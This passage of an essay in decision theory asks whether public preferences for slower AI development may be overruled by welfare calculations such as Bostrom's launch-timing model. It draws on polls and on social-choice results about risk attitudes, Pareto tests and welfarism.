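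### What people have in mind

People who clearly want slower AI may not be worried about dying. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned the killer robots in the film *Terminator*. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

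When respondents rate several dangers, they often rate them about equally. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% said it of the concentration of power in whoever builds it. Other objections have little to do with anyone's prospects. In a survey on AI in science and technology, 59% of Americans agreed that using AI will cross boundaries that should not be crossed, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026).

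The truck driver's fear of losing his job counts on the preference-based test because a launch might cause that loss, even though Bostrom's simplest model leaves it out. But a government could ease his fear with a pension or retraining, without delaying AI, and he might then change his mind about the pace. A pension would not reassure someone who fears extinction. The majority's agreement may also be partly spurious unanimity, with one person saying "too fast" because she expects AI to do every job within ten years, and another because he thinks companies are forcing an unreliable product on everyone.

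The questions are also mostly about the country, whereas the preference-based test is about each person's own prospects. But Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. That question is closer to the test, but "day-to-day" leads people to think about work, school and shopping rather than how long they might live.

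Another Quinnipiac question is similar in structure to Ana's choice. Most people would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool had proved more accurate. A theorist who counted only correct diagnoses might think these people were choosing against their own interests. The respondents could reply that a doctor and a machine together might do better than either alone, or that they want someone to explain the result and take responsibility for it.

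In Bostrom's models, older people have the most to gain from an early launch, so age should make a clear difference if people answer polls with their own lifespans in mind. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Opponents of superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's poll were also older than average. In the AP-NORC poll, however, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60. These mixed results suggest that most respondents were not working out whether they would live to see a cure for ageing, though older people may have other reasons for caution, such as concern for their grandchildren.

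Attitudes to risk seem to play some part in support for AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked people how willing they were to take risks, from 0 to 10, and how far they agreed with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Each extra point of willingness went with about 0.2 points more agreement, a difference of about two points between the most cautious people and the boldest. This is a correlation, and bold people may support AI for some other reason, such as a greater interest in technology.

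Some of the disagreement about the pace of AI may come from different beliefs about how likely its harms are. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI researchers to rate 18 possible harms. They also asked whether society should pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI progress to address the risks. The voters rated the harms as both more likely and worse than the researchers did, and preferred a slower pace. Both groups thought existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but more damaging.

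Researchers themselves may have become more cautious since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A theorist can't therefore assume that people want slower AI only because they know less than the experts. (Whether poorly informed answers should count for less is a question in its own right.)

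### From a majority to everyone

The Pareto test requires more than a majority. About 8% of American adults, or roughly 20 million people, think AI is developing too slowly. If even one of them prefers faster AI for their own sake, slowing it down is not an ex ante Pareto improvement on the preference-based test. Likewise, speeding it up fails the test if anyone in the much larger "too fast" group prefers slower AI for their own sake. Pollsters can find people who disagree, but no sample could prove that all 340 million people in the country agree. Theories of collective decisions address how much weight a majority deserves.

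The polls support the strongest conclusions about the United States. When pollsters ask Americans to choose between developing AI more slowly with safety rules and as fast as possible with fewer rules, a large majority chooses the slower path, and few want to go faster. This preference holds in both parties and has lasted through several changes of wording since 2023. The preference is for slowing down under enforceable rules, since most voters would rather have mandatory standards than a ban.

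## When a stated preference may be corrected

A theorist can read these polls and still believe that faster AI would be better for most of the people who said "slower". She may think they have the odds wrong or haven't understood what they stand to gain, and she will be right about some of them. Whether that entitles her to overrule them depends on why they said "slower".

### A vote for delay from someone who counts only years

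Suppose Dan is risk-neutral and cares only about how long he can expect to live. He thinks launching AI today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. According to Bostrom's basic model, he should want to wait 9.4 years. Dan would tell a pollster that he wants AI development to go slower, and so would someone who puts the risk at 5% but hates gambling with her life. The pollster couldn't tell from that answer alone whether a respondent thinks the risk is high or is averse to taking risks.

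In Bostrom's models, a person's estimate of the risk usually matters more than their attitude to it. The delays below assume 10% safety progress a year, a 3% discount rate, and that life is twice as good after a launch.

| Initial catastrophe probability | Risk-neutral | Risk aversion (γ) of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
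| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Going from the top row to the bottom adds at least 11 years, while going from left to right adds less than two. Two risk-neutral people who agree on a 50% risk may still want different launch dates if they disagree about the pace of safety research.

Age gives many people another reason to prefer delay. Bostrom's model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, the constant rate that produces an average of 40 remaining years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people face a low risk for decades and a high one at the end, so the model overstates what they lose by waiting.

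Take a healthy 22-year-old with a yearly risk of 0.07%, and offer her the ten-year delay from the Queensland survey, which cuts the catastrophe probability from 5% to 0.5%. With an immediate launch, her life expectancy is 1,330 years, the same as everyone else's. With the delay, it is

$$10+0.993\times 0.995\times 1400\approx 1393\text{ years}$$

She should support the delay even if she is risk-neutral, cares only about herself and fully expects the 1,400 years. So should anyone whose risk of dying stays below about 0.5% a year over the decade, which includes most healthy adults up to middle age. The average person still loses by waiting, but a realistic death rate reduces the loss from 240 years of life expectancy in Bostrom's model to roughly 30. So part of the apparent conflict between that survey and the welfare-based test comes from a simplification in the model.

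### Which answers contain a mistake?

Evidence can correct Dan's 50% estimate. If he got it by misreading a headline, the theorist can show him the article. But expert estimates range from below 0.01% to above 95%, so she can't call his figure an error merely because hers is lower.

A theorist who finds an error in a stated preference should correct only that error. Suppose Ana thinks the launch has a 70% chance of killing her, and good evidence lowers her estimate to 50%. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, she still refuses, because she would accept only a risk below 37%. A theorist who corrects the 70% and then concludes that Ana would be better off with the launch, because 50 expected years are more than 40, has also replaced Ana's attitude to risk, which was not a mistake.

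Other respondents accept the danger but doubt the reward. Suppose a woman cares only about how many years she lives. She thinks a successful launch has a 1% chance of giving her 1,400 years, perhaps because she expects the treatments to go to the rich, and that otherwise she will live her ordinary 40. A successful launch would then give her 53.6 years on average, and the highest risk she should accept falls from 97% to 25%. The theorist may be more hopeful, but has no record of how societies share out a cure for ageing.

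We can't tell from people's behaviour how much they believe in such promises or want what is on offer. Discussing his paper on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, Bostrom remarked that few people sign up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thinks there is a decent chance that current methods preserve people well enough, and blames social obstacles for the lack of interest. But people may also stay away because they think it won't work or don't want to wake up in a distant century.

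Another participant in the discussion feared outcomes worse than death, such as a future in which powerful people align AI with their own wishes and could keep everyone else in servitude forever. Someone replied that servitude would make no economic sense once machines did everything better than people, though this wouldn't rule out cruelty for its own sake. Even a modest fear of this kind can change the calculation. Suppose the good future and the miserable one would each last 1,400 years, and a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good. Launching is then better than 40 ordinary years only if the good future is at least three percentage points more likely than the miserable one, however small the chance of extinction.

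Other people believe the long life is possible but don't want it. A theorist can sometimes say that what a person prefers is bad for them. Mongin, in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), gives the example of preferring to go on smoking even though stopping would be better on the whole. But someone with the "full cup" view, unlike that smoker, disagrees with the theorist about what is good for them. One LessWrong participant pointed out that many people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and asked whether a calculation like Bostrom's should use their preferences or those of enthusiasts for life extension, which more information about AI won't settle.

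The theorist has even weaker grounds for correcting someone's caution about risk. Unless the caution is extreme, she can't point to any fact that the person has missed.

Someone who says "slower" for her grandchildren's sake hasn't made a mistake either. Bostrom suspects that such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also have parents and grandparents who may not live through a delay. In his basic model, Dan's wait of 9.4 years would take about 340 expected years of life from a grandmother with 8 years left and give about 295 to a grandchild with 65 years left. If she has two such grandchildren and counts a year of their lives as 0.7 of a year of her own, she should want the delay. But a grandchild who gives the same weight to two such grandparents should want the launch.

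The cancelling works only among people alive now. Haggstrom objects that he also cares about future generations, and that Bostrom's analysis doesn't account for this. The theorist may leave out all such concerns when she calculates the grandmother's own prospects, but she can't then report that the grandmother really wants faster AI.

Misunderstanding is the best reason to correct a stated preference. A respondent may think the question is about chatbots, or may not realise that some people who would die during the delay might otherwise have been cured. The obvious remedy is to explain and ask again.

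Bostrom gives a similar list in footnote 14 of his paper, after arguing that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch. He says their stated preferences may not show this because people have different beliefs about how risky AI is and how good life would be afterwards, or about matters outside his analysis, such as theology. They may also care about a grandchild or possible future generations, misunderstand their own rational interests, or adjust their answers to be socially acceptable. Some may want AI sooner for glory, profit or influence.

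That last item gives a reason to distrust some of the people who say "faster". The footnote shows how preferences could diverge from interests in either direction, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how common any of these reasons is. A theorist who cites the footnote against the polls still has to show that most of the answers come from misunderstanding rather than from one of the legitimate reasons.

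### Informed preferences

Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people express from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good frame of mind for choosing. He thought social choices should respect the true preferences when the two differ, but he excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, even if people would still have them when fully informed.

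Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, treats preferences as evidence about what is good for people. He does not think that satisfying a preference in itself makes a person's life go well. In his view, the evidence is reliable only when people are well informed and choosing in their own interest. For example, you can infer little about what a diner likes from his order if he can't read the menu or is ordering for his daughter.

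More information wouldn't stop the grandmother from caring about her grandchildren, so her preference for delay can be a true preference in Harsanyi's sense, but Hausman would not treat it as evidence about her own welfare. The two views largely agree about Ana. She knows the odds, thinks only of herself and still refuses. Her preference is therefore true in Harsanyi's sense and good evidence of her welfare in Hausman's, so the theorist's figure of 50 now needs defending.

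Under either view, the theorist has to predict what an uninformed respondent would want after learning the facts, and she may be tempted to predict that a well-informed person would agree with her. A survey could test her prediction by telling people the odds, the possible lifespans and the expected deaths during a delay, and then asking which path they prefer. If most of them still chose the slower path, she could no longer attribute that choice to ignorance.

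Societies sometimes overrule people without waiting for them to be persuaded. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who noted in 1947 that the law doesn't let even sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best, or sell themselves. But rules like these mostly stop people from harming themselves, whereas overruling a preference for slower AI development would expose people to a risk of death they had declined.

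On LessWrong, the AI risk researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection to the comparison with surgery. He said that Bostrom's analysis gives no place to the patient's preferences and leaves a utilitarian planner to decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom disagreed, saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the trade-offs can help inform it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also implies that a patient may still refuse surgery after hearing the results.

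One way to limit paternalism is to restrict what a theorist may count as welfare. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asks for a public standard of welfare that each person can, as far as is reasonable, recognise as covering what she wants for herself and weighting those things as she does. A simple count of life-years fails that requirement for anyone who thinks a normal lifespan contains most of what she wants. Haggstrom instead asks for consent. He accepts that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks builders should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

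### Agreement for opposite reasons

All these corrections apply to one person at a time. Spurious unanimity is a different problem, because people's agreement can prove very little even when each person's preference is rational and well considered.

Mongin imagines a poor country with old crafts and a gentle way of life, across a river from a rich country that is modernising fast. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country want one. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in so many goods and businesses that it ends traditions they consider backward, and they welcome this. The rest love those traditions and expect only a little extra traffic and convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case for building it on their agreement.

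He also gives the example in algebra, which applies to AI as well. Suppose that slowing AI down will leave either governments or large companies in control of it, and that going fast will leave the other group in control. Farid wants governments in control and thinks there is an 80% chance that a slowdown would put them there. Greta wants companies in control and thinks there is an 80% chance that a slowdown would favor them, because only big firms can afford to comply with the new rules. If each scores their preferred result as 1 and the other as 0, a slowdown has an expected value of 0.8 for both of them, and going fast has an expected value of 0.2.

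If Farid and Greta both assign the same probability q to a slowdown favouring governments, the slowdown is worth q to Farid and 1 − q to Greta, while speed is worth 1 − q to Farid and q to Greta. No value of q makes the slowdown better for both.

Mongin says that when people hold the same preference for conflicting reasons, their agreement gives an observer no reason to adopt that preference or the opposite one. His argument therefore doesn't show that people like these would be better off with speed.

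He considers a narrower principle, under which a unanimous preference binds the observer only if people also agree on the probabilities and how good the outcomes are. But he thinks this fails too, because people can reach the same probability from different evidence. His example uses balls drawn from an urn, but the reasoning also applies to safety tests.

Two testers each check a different half of an AI system, and each half has a 5% chance of containing a fault. One fault is harmless, but two would be fatal. Each tester finds a fault but doesn't know what the other has found, so each puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% and favours a launch. They agree on the odds and want the same things. But a tester who had found nothing would have put the probability at zero, so anyone who hears "5%" from both can work out that there are two faults and that the launch would kill everyone. The testers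 can avoid this problem by sharing their findings first.

### Improvement under a shared belief

Two groups of economists have proposed tests that settle some of these cases without deciding whose beliefs are right. Both groups started with financial markets, where people with different beliefs bet against each other. If one person thinks there is an 80% chance of a cure for ageing by 2040 and another thinks 20%, each expects to profit from an even bet. Both therefore prefer betting to not betting, although the bet creates nothing and one of them must lose.

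Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), add a second condition to the usual Pareto principle. Everyone involved must prefer A to B by their own beliefs. There must also be some single belief q under which A would be better than B for all of them:

$$\sum_s q(s)\,u_i(A,s)>\sum_s q(s)\,u_i(B,s)\quad\text{for every person } i$$

Here u_i is person i's own utility. The shared belief q doesn't have to be true, and nobody has to hold it. The bet on ageing fails this test because no single probability gives both sides an expected profit. Farid and Greta's slowdown fails it for the same reason.

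Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong set a stricter standard in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014). They count any belief that someone in the group holds as reasonable, along with any weighted average of those beliefs. An option passes if it is better for everyone than the alternative under every reasonable belief.

Ben and Carla show the difference. Both preferred the slower path, but for conflicting reasons. Ben put the chance of death at 10% but saw no value in living beyond another 40 years. Carla valued all 100 years but put the chance of death at 70%. If both put the chance at 70%, the launch is worth 12 to Ben and 30 to Carla, and the slower path is worth 40 to each, so the slower path passes the first test. If both put it at 30%, the launch is worth 70 to Carla, more than the slower path, so the slower path fails the second test. The launch fails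 both tests because Ben has nothing to gain from it at any probability.

Both tests deal only with disagreement about probabilities and leave people's values and caution unchanged. This makes them much less paternalistic than replacing people's answers with a theorist's calculation.

To see what the tests imply for a range of catastrophe probabilities, suppose two people must choose between 40 certain years of life and a launch that offers 1,400. The first counts every year equally and gains from the launch if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. The second values additional years less and less, with a τ of 20 years, and gains only if the risk is below 13.5%. In the last column, the shared belief must lie within the range of catastrophe probabilities, a stricter condition than Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler require.

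| Range of reasonable catastrophe probabilities | Better for both under every belief in the range | Better for both under at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10% | Launch | Launch |
| 5–25% | Neither | Launch |
| 20–90% | Neither | Neither |
| 95–99% | Neither | Slower path |
| 98–99% | Slower path | Slower path |

The strict test requires one option to be better for both people under every belief in the range. If the range covers most of the expert estimates, neither option passes. The test gives a clear answer only when the range is narrow, and then differences in belief cause little of the disagreement. A launch can do well in the last column and still fail Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test, because that test also requires both people to prefer the launch given their own beliefs.

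Agreeing on a probability wouldn't reconcile the young and the old either. Suppose safety improves by 10% a year and the choice is between launching now and waiting ten years. The healthy 22-year-old gains life expectancy by waiting at any initial risk above zero. Someone with 8 years left gains by waiting only if the initial risk is above about 79%. Launching now isn't better for both at any risk they might agree on, and waiting is better for both only if they agree that the risk is very high. If both said "slower" in a poll, their answer would pass Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test, since an 80% risk would justify that answer for both. It would fail the strict test if any reasonable person put the risk at 20%.

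### Do the two versions coincide anyway?

Stated preferences would need less correction if people's preferences were usually close to what is good for them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that they are, at least for choices about AI, because most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, all of whom are alive now. If so, calculating existing people's welfare should give much the same result as asking for their preferences.

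A critic replied that people also have a strong, if not very coherent, concern for the future of humanity. Matthew Barnett, who posts as MatthewJBar, asked how anyone could test that claim, and said that almost every measure he could think of seemed to falsify it. People's saving habits and impatience don't suggest much concern for the distant future. They are having fewer children than ever. Political debates are nearly all about the living, and even climate change, the main exception, keeps losing out to cheap fuel. He also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were asked in the simplest way didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. (Far more of Schubert's participants did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.)

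The critic pointed to climate policies planned over decades and nuclear waste rules planned over centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much less on such things than on the current population, and burden future generations with debt. He thinks governments come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. The critic accepted that people don't care equally about future people, but said this is very different from not minding extinction so long as everyone alive has a happy life.

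That distinction weakens much of Barnett's evidence. A family that saves more money doesn't noticeably improve humanity's chances of survival, so its low savings are little evidence of how much it values humanity's survival. Similarly, a couple who want no children may still be horrified at the thought of nobody having any.

Barnett also argued that this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh people's interest in their own lives. The Queensland delay, which would cut the risk of extinction by 4.5 percentage points, gives a rough idea of how strong. If the average person would lose 240 years of life expectancy, as in Bostrom's model, she should support the delay only if humanity's survival matters as much to her as 5,300 years of her own life. With a realistic death rate and a loss of about 30 years, the figure is under 700 years, or half of the life she hopes for. That is still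 a lot, but many parents might value their grandchildren's chance to grow up that much.

Even if Barnett is right about future generations, he has removed only one of the reasons why preferences and expected welfare differ. Ana, for example, was thinking only of herself when she refused the launch.

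## Proofs that respecting preferences and promoting welfare can conflict

The two tests can conflict even if everyone is like Ana, who knows the odds, reasons well and thinks only of herself, so that there are no mistakes to correct. Several philosophers and economists have proved that no account of which outcomes are good always satisfies both tests. But most of their examples depend on one person doing better than another, whereas a catastrophe that kills everyone affects people alike.

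### A coin toss between two patients

Cibinel gives the simplest example. Two patients have a moderate illness that puts each one's welfare at 0, and a full cure would raise it to 10. One medicine will fully cure one patient and do nothing for the other, and each patient is equally likely to be the one cured. Another will certainly give both a partial recovery, to 5.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
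| Risky medicine | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Safe medicine | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

Both medicines give each patient an expected welfare of 5, so the choice between them depends only on attitude to risk. Cibinel thinks reasonable people can differ in that attitude.

Suppose both patients are risk-seeking and prefer the risky medicine. If we defer to what everyone affected prefers, the risky medicine is better. An option can hardly be better overall unless it turns out better in at least one possible state (a principle called dominance). So for at least one result of the coin toss, 10 for one patient and 0 for the other must be better than 5 each. Since the two patients have the same attitude to risk, it shouldn't matter which of them gets the 10, so 10 and 0 is better than 5 each whichever way the coin lands.

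If both patients are instead risk-averse and prefer the safe medicine, the same steps lead to the opposite conclusion, that 5 and 5 is better than 10 and 0.

A welfarist can't agree to both. Welfarism is the view that an outcome's goodness depends only on how well off each person is in it. The welfare levels in the table are the same in both cases, so a welfarist has to rank 10 and 0 against 5 and 5 the same way in each. If she thinks equality matters, she will overrule the risk-seekers. If she simply adds up welfare, as utilitarians do, she will call the medicines equally good and overrule both pairs of patients.

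The conflict arises whether the patients follow expected utility theory, Buchak's alternative or any other theory of rational choice that lets them rank the medicines consistently and allows both attitudes to risk.

### The price of giving up welfarism

Perhaps the welfarist is wrong, and a bad result is less regrettable if the person who suffers it wanted to take the risk. Cibinel leans towards giving up welfarism, but proves that doing so has a drawback. His proof uses a case that Broome described in 1991 and Simon Blessenohl developed in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020).

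Of two people, one likes risk and the other dislikes it. One of them must gamble on a coin toss for 10 or 0, while the other gets 5 for certain. The table lists the risk-seeker's welfare first.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| The risk-seeker gambles | 10 and 5 | 0 and 5 |
| The risk-averse person gambles | 5 and 10 | 5 and 0 |

Both people want the risk-seeker to gamble. But whoever gambles, one person gets 10 and the other 5 on heads, and one gets 5 and the other 0 on tails. If it doesn't matter who gets which amount, the two options are equally good in every state, so dominance implies that neither is better. Blessenohl shows that when people differ in their attitudes to risk, nobody can always defer to a unanimous preference, respect dominance and remain indifferent to who gets what.

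Cibinel's second theorem applies this to people who have given up welfarism. If they want to keep both deference and dominance, they must reject one of two very plausible claims:

- When no risk is involved, swapping who gets what makes an option neither better nor worse.
- Two outcomes are equally good if each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other.

On what Cibinel calls the Risk-Priority View, swapping who gets what can matter. A planner converts each person's welfare into a utility that reflects their attitude to risk, then adds up the utilities. Ten units of welfare might count as 10 for a risk-neutral person and 8 for a risk-averse one, while two units count as 2 and 3. If the planner can help only one of them, she should choose the risk-neutral person if she has ten units to give and the risk-averse person if she has two. Their attitudes to risk determine whom she should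 help even though neither of them faces any risk.

The alternative is to let outcomes with equal welfare differ in value. Cibinel's example is the Unanimity Rule, which holds that one outcome is at least as good as another if and only if everyone likes the choice that led to it at least as much as the choice that led to the other. Suppose everyone prefers a launch to the slower path, and the launch kills them all. Under this rule, extinction is a better outcome than anything the slower path could have produced.

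Milder rules also face some form of this problem. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that, given one widely accepted technical assumption, any view that can value two outcomes differently when everyone's welfare is the same in both will sometimes favour an outcome in which everyone is worse off. Cibinel accepts that people who reject welfarism still need to explain how welfare matters.

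### When everyone prefers the smaller total

Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty* gives an example, with two equally likely states, in which deference conflicts with nearly everyone's idea of a good distribution. Worries about deference may therefore extend beyond egalitarians and others who value fair shares, even to utilitarians.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
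| Option A | 0 and 2.7 | 7 and 2.7 |
| Option B | 1.9 and 1.9 | 4.9 and 4.9 |

The first person is risk-neutral. A has an expected welfare of 3.5 for her and B one of 3.4, so she prefers A.

The second person gets 2.7 from A in either state. B has a higher expected welfare, but he is cautious and uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p². B guarantees him 1.9 and offers an even chance of 3 more, so to him it is worth

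$$1.9+0.5^2\times 3=2.65$$

He also prefers A, though only just.

But B has the larger total in both states, 3.8 against 2.7 in the first and 9.8 against 9.7 in the second, and it divides the total equally. Utilitarians, egalitarians and anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore choose B. If they defer to the two people's preferences instead, they must choose an option they know will turn out worse.

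The numbers are close, but Nissan-Rozen shows that one can construct a table like this whenever one person is risk-neutral and another gives any extra weight to the worse of two equally likely states. The problem also arises without Buchak's formula. If the second person instead follows expected utility theory, with the power formula and a γ of 3, B is worth about the same to him as a certain 2.5, and he still prefers A.

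Nissan-Rozen doesn't say which principle to reject, but he points out an awkward consequence of choosing B. Neither person thinks B gives them the better prospect, so whatever makes B better must be good for the group without being good for any of its members. Critics have long made this complaint about egalitarians who value equality for its own sake, and it also applies to utilitarians who choose B.

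### One person is enough

In all these examples, the planner has to weigh one person against another, but Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) proved in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that a similar conflict arises even for a single person. They start from three principles. The first is that we should respect a person's preferences between gambles. The second is that if one situation is at least as good as another in every state, it is at least as good overall. The third is that when there is no risk, a person's attitude to risk doesn't affect how well off she is.

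Imagine two versions of Ana who value years of life equally but differ in caution. One is risk-neutral, and the other's utility is the square root of her welfare. A launch with even chances of death today and another 100 years of life leaves them equally well off in every state. It must therefore be equally good for both, as must 40 certain years on the slower path. But the launch is better than the slower path for the risk-neutral Ana and worse for the cautious one, which is a contradiction.

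Fleurbaey and Zuber see two reasonable ways to avoid the conflict. A planner can treat caution as a burden, so that a cautious person counts as worse off than a bold one with the same life, even if neither faces any risk. Or she can respect people's ranking of risk-free outcomes but replace their attitude to gambles with one that society finds acceptable.

They are less attracted to giving up dominance. A planner could give it up by valuing each gamble at the certain lifespan that the person finds equally good. The launch is then worth 50 years to Ana if she is risk-neutral and 25 if she is cautious. Persuading her to stop minding risk would therefore double the launch's value to her without adding a day to her life in any state. Fleurbaey and Zuber give the example of an education programme that makes future people less averse to risk, at their own expense. It leaves them poorer in every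 state but can still count as an improvement by this measure.

### A planner who knows that someone will lose

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, attack deference more directly. They consider policies that slightly improve everyone's prospects but leave the people who turn out to be unlucky much worse off. Their real-life example is an American health task force's 2009 decision about whether to recommend mammograms.

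Suppose a planner must choose between giving two people 5 units of welfare each and tossing a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. The toss has an expected welfare of 5.5 for each person, so both would prefer it if they were risk-neutral, but only because they don't know which of them will get nothing. The planner thinks 5 each is a better result than 11 and 0, so she would choose it if she knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails. Since she already knows what she would choose with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose it now.

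The planner could tell the loser that the toss was a good bet for him and that he wanted it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument implies that this isn't enough, because she knew that someone would end up with nothing. Nissan-Rozen agrees that deferring to people's preferences is controversial, but doubts that a planner can reject deference under risk and keep it when outcomes are certain. Such a planner would hardly ever defer, because almost nothing that a government distributes has a certain outcome. A transplant patient's body may reject the kidney, for example, and a new house may burn down.

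### What each camp gives up

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give up deference in some cases, while others keep it and give up dominance. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* traces one such approach to the economist Peter Diamond, writing in 1967. A planner who takes this approach cares about equality in people's prospects rather than in their final shares. She can approve of a coin toss between two people because it gives each a fair chance, even if she would dislike either result. But she may want to cancel the toss as soon as she learns who has won.

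Cibinel would rather give up welfarism. Harsanyi keeps all three principles by restricting people's attitudes to risk. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, rational people are never cautious or bold about their own welfare, so neither of Cibinel's pairs of patients can exist, and Nissan-Rozen's second person prefers B. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's case is unaffected, because the people in it are already risk-neutral. Harsanyi has to answer it by denying that equality matters in itself.

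Dietrich (2025), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, objects that Harsanyi assumes without argument that society should be neutral about risks to welfare, and so overrules people who aren't. He proposes "risk-impartial utilitarianism", in which society adopts people's average attitude to risk. This is more respectful than imposing risk neutrality on everyone, but it won't make a planner defer to people's preferences in Cibinel's example. Total welfare there is 10 however the coin lands, so a planner who judges results by the total faces no risk, and the planner's attitude to risk makes no difference.

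### If a launch kills everyone or benefits everyone

Suppose everyone faces Ana's choice, and the launch either works for all of them or kills them all. For two people, the table is:

| | Launch works | Launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 100 and 100 | 0 and 0 |
| Slower path | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 |

If both people are as cautious as Ana, deferring to them implies that the slower path is better. Dominance then requires that the slower path turn out better in at least one state. This condition is met because 40 years each is better than immediate death. If both are bold, deferring to them implies that the launch is better, and dominance requires only that 100 years each be better than 40. A welfarist can accept both conclusions without contradiction.

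Cibinel's example can't be reconstructed with extinction risk, because it needs a gamble that is risky for each person but not for the group. The risky medicine in the example always cures one patient, so the planner knows how outcomes will be distributed but not which patient will be cured. The risk of extinction is exactly the same for the group as for each of its members.

The other two-person examples fail for related reasons. Blessenohl's depends on swapping two people's results, which changes nothing if the results are the same. In Nissan-Rozen's, everyone prefers the option with the smaller total in every state. But if everyone fares alike, a smaller total means less for each person, and nobody would prefer to have less in every state. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's advice doesn't settle the matter either. With full information, a planner would launch if the system was safe and refuse if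 it wasn't, so she can't know in advance which she would choose.

In this pure case, deference is compatible with dominance, impartiality and welfarism, even if people differ in their caution. We can satisfy all four by asking each person how many guaranteed years would be as good as each option, then averaging the answers. If everyone is like Ana, the launch scores 25 and the slower path 40. A theorist who launches anyway, because 50 expected years are more than 40, can't appeal to an impossibility theorem. She could defer to everyone by giving up only her own neutrality about risk.

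Fleurbaey and Zuber's second theorem does cover people "in the same boat". It extends the puzzle of the two Anas to whole populations, so the contradiction appears only when a planner compares a launch in a cautious population with the same launch in a bold one. Someone deciding about AI can usually avoid that comparison, since the launch and the slower path would affect the same people with the same attitudes. They might need the comparison if the decision would change how people feel about risk, or if they had to judge the prospects of future generations whose preferences nobody knows yet.

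### If delay kills some people

Real choices about AI are less simple because people would die during a delay, about 620 million of them over ten years at the current rate. A planner can predict that number quite accurately without knowing who most of the dead will be, so these deaths are much more like Cibinel's coin toss than like extinction.

Suppose two people are the same age. If they wait for a safer and better system, one will die of a disease before it arrives and the other will live for 100 years, but nobody knows which of them will die. If they launch a cruder system now, both will certainly live for 50 years.

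| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 |
| Launch now | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

This example repeats the two medicines case with every number multiplied by ten, so a welfarist can't always defer to people's preferences. Adding the same small risk of killing everyone to both options doesn't change this. The cautious people here want to launch, since waiting is the gamble.

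Now suppose that launching early adds a 10% risk of extinction. Waiting is then better on anybody's view in at least one state, namely when the launch would have killed both people. So if two risk-seekers prefer to wait, a welfarist can defer to them without judging that 100 and 0 is better than 50 and 50. Half of Cibinel's proof no longer works, and the welfarist can defer to both risk-seeking and cautious pairs as long as she thinks 50 and 50 is the better distribution.

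A theorist who adds up life-years doesn't think so, and she still has a conflict. If both people have Ana's square-root utility, the launch is worth

$$0.9\times\sqrt{50}\approx 6.4$$

to each of them, while waiting is worth only 0.5 × √100 = 5. They would both launch, and would go on preferring it until the risk of extinction reached about 29%. But waiting produces a total of 100 years in every state, whereas the launch produces either 100 or none. The launch never has the larger total, so the theorist must overrule both people or give up dominance. In this case people's caution favours faster AI and the theorist's total favours slower AI, the reverse of Ana's original choice.

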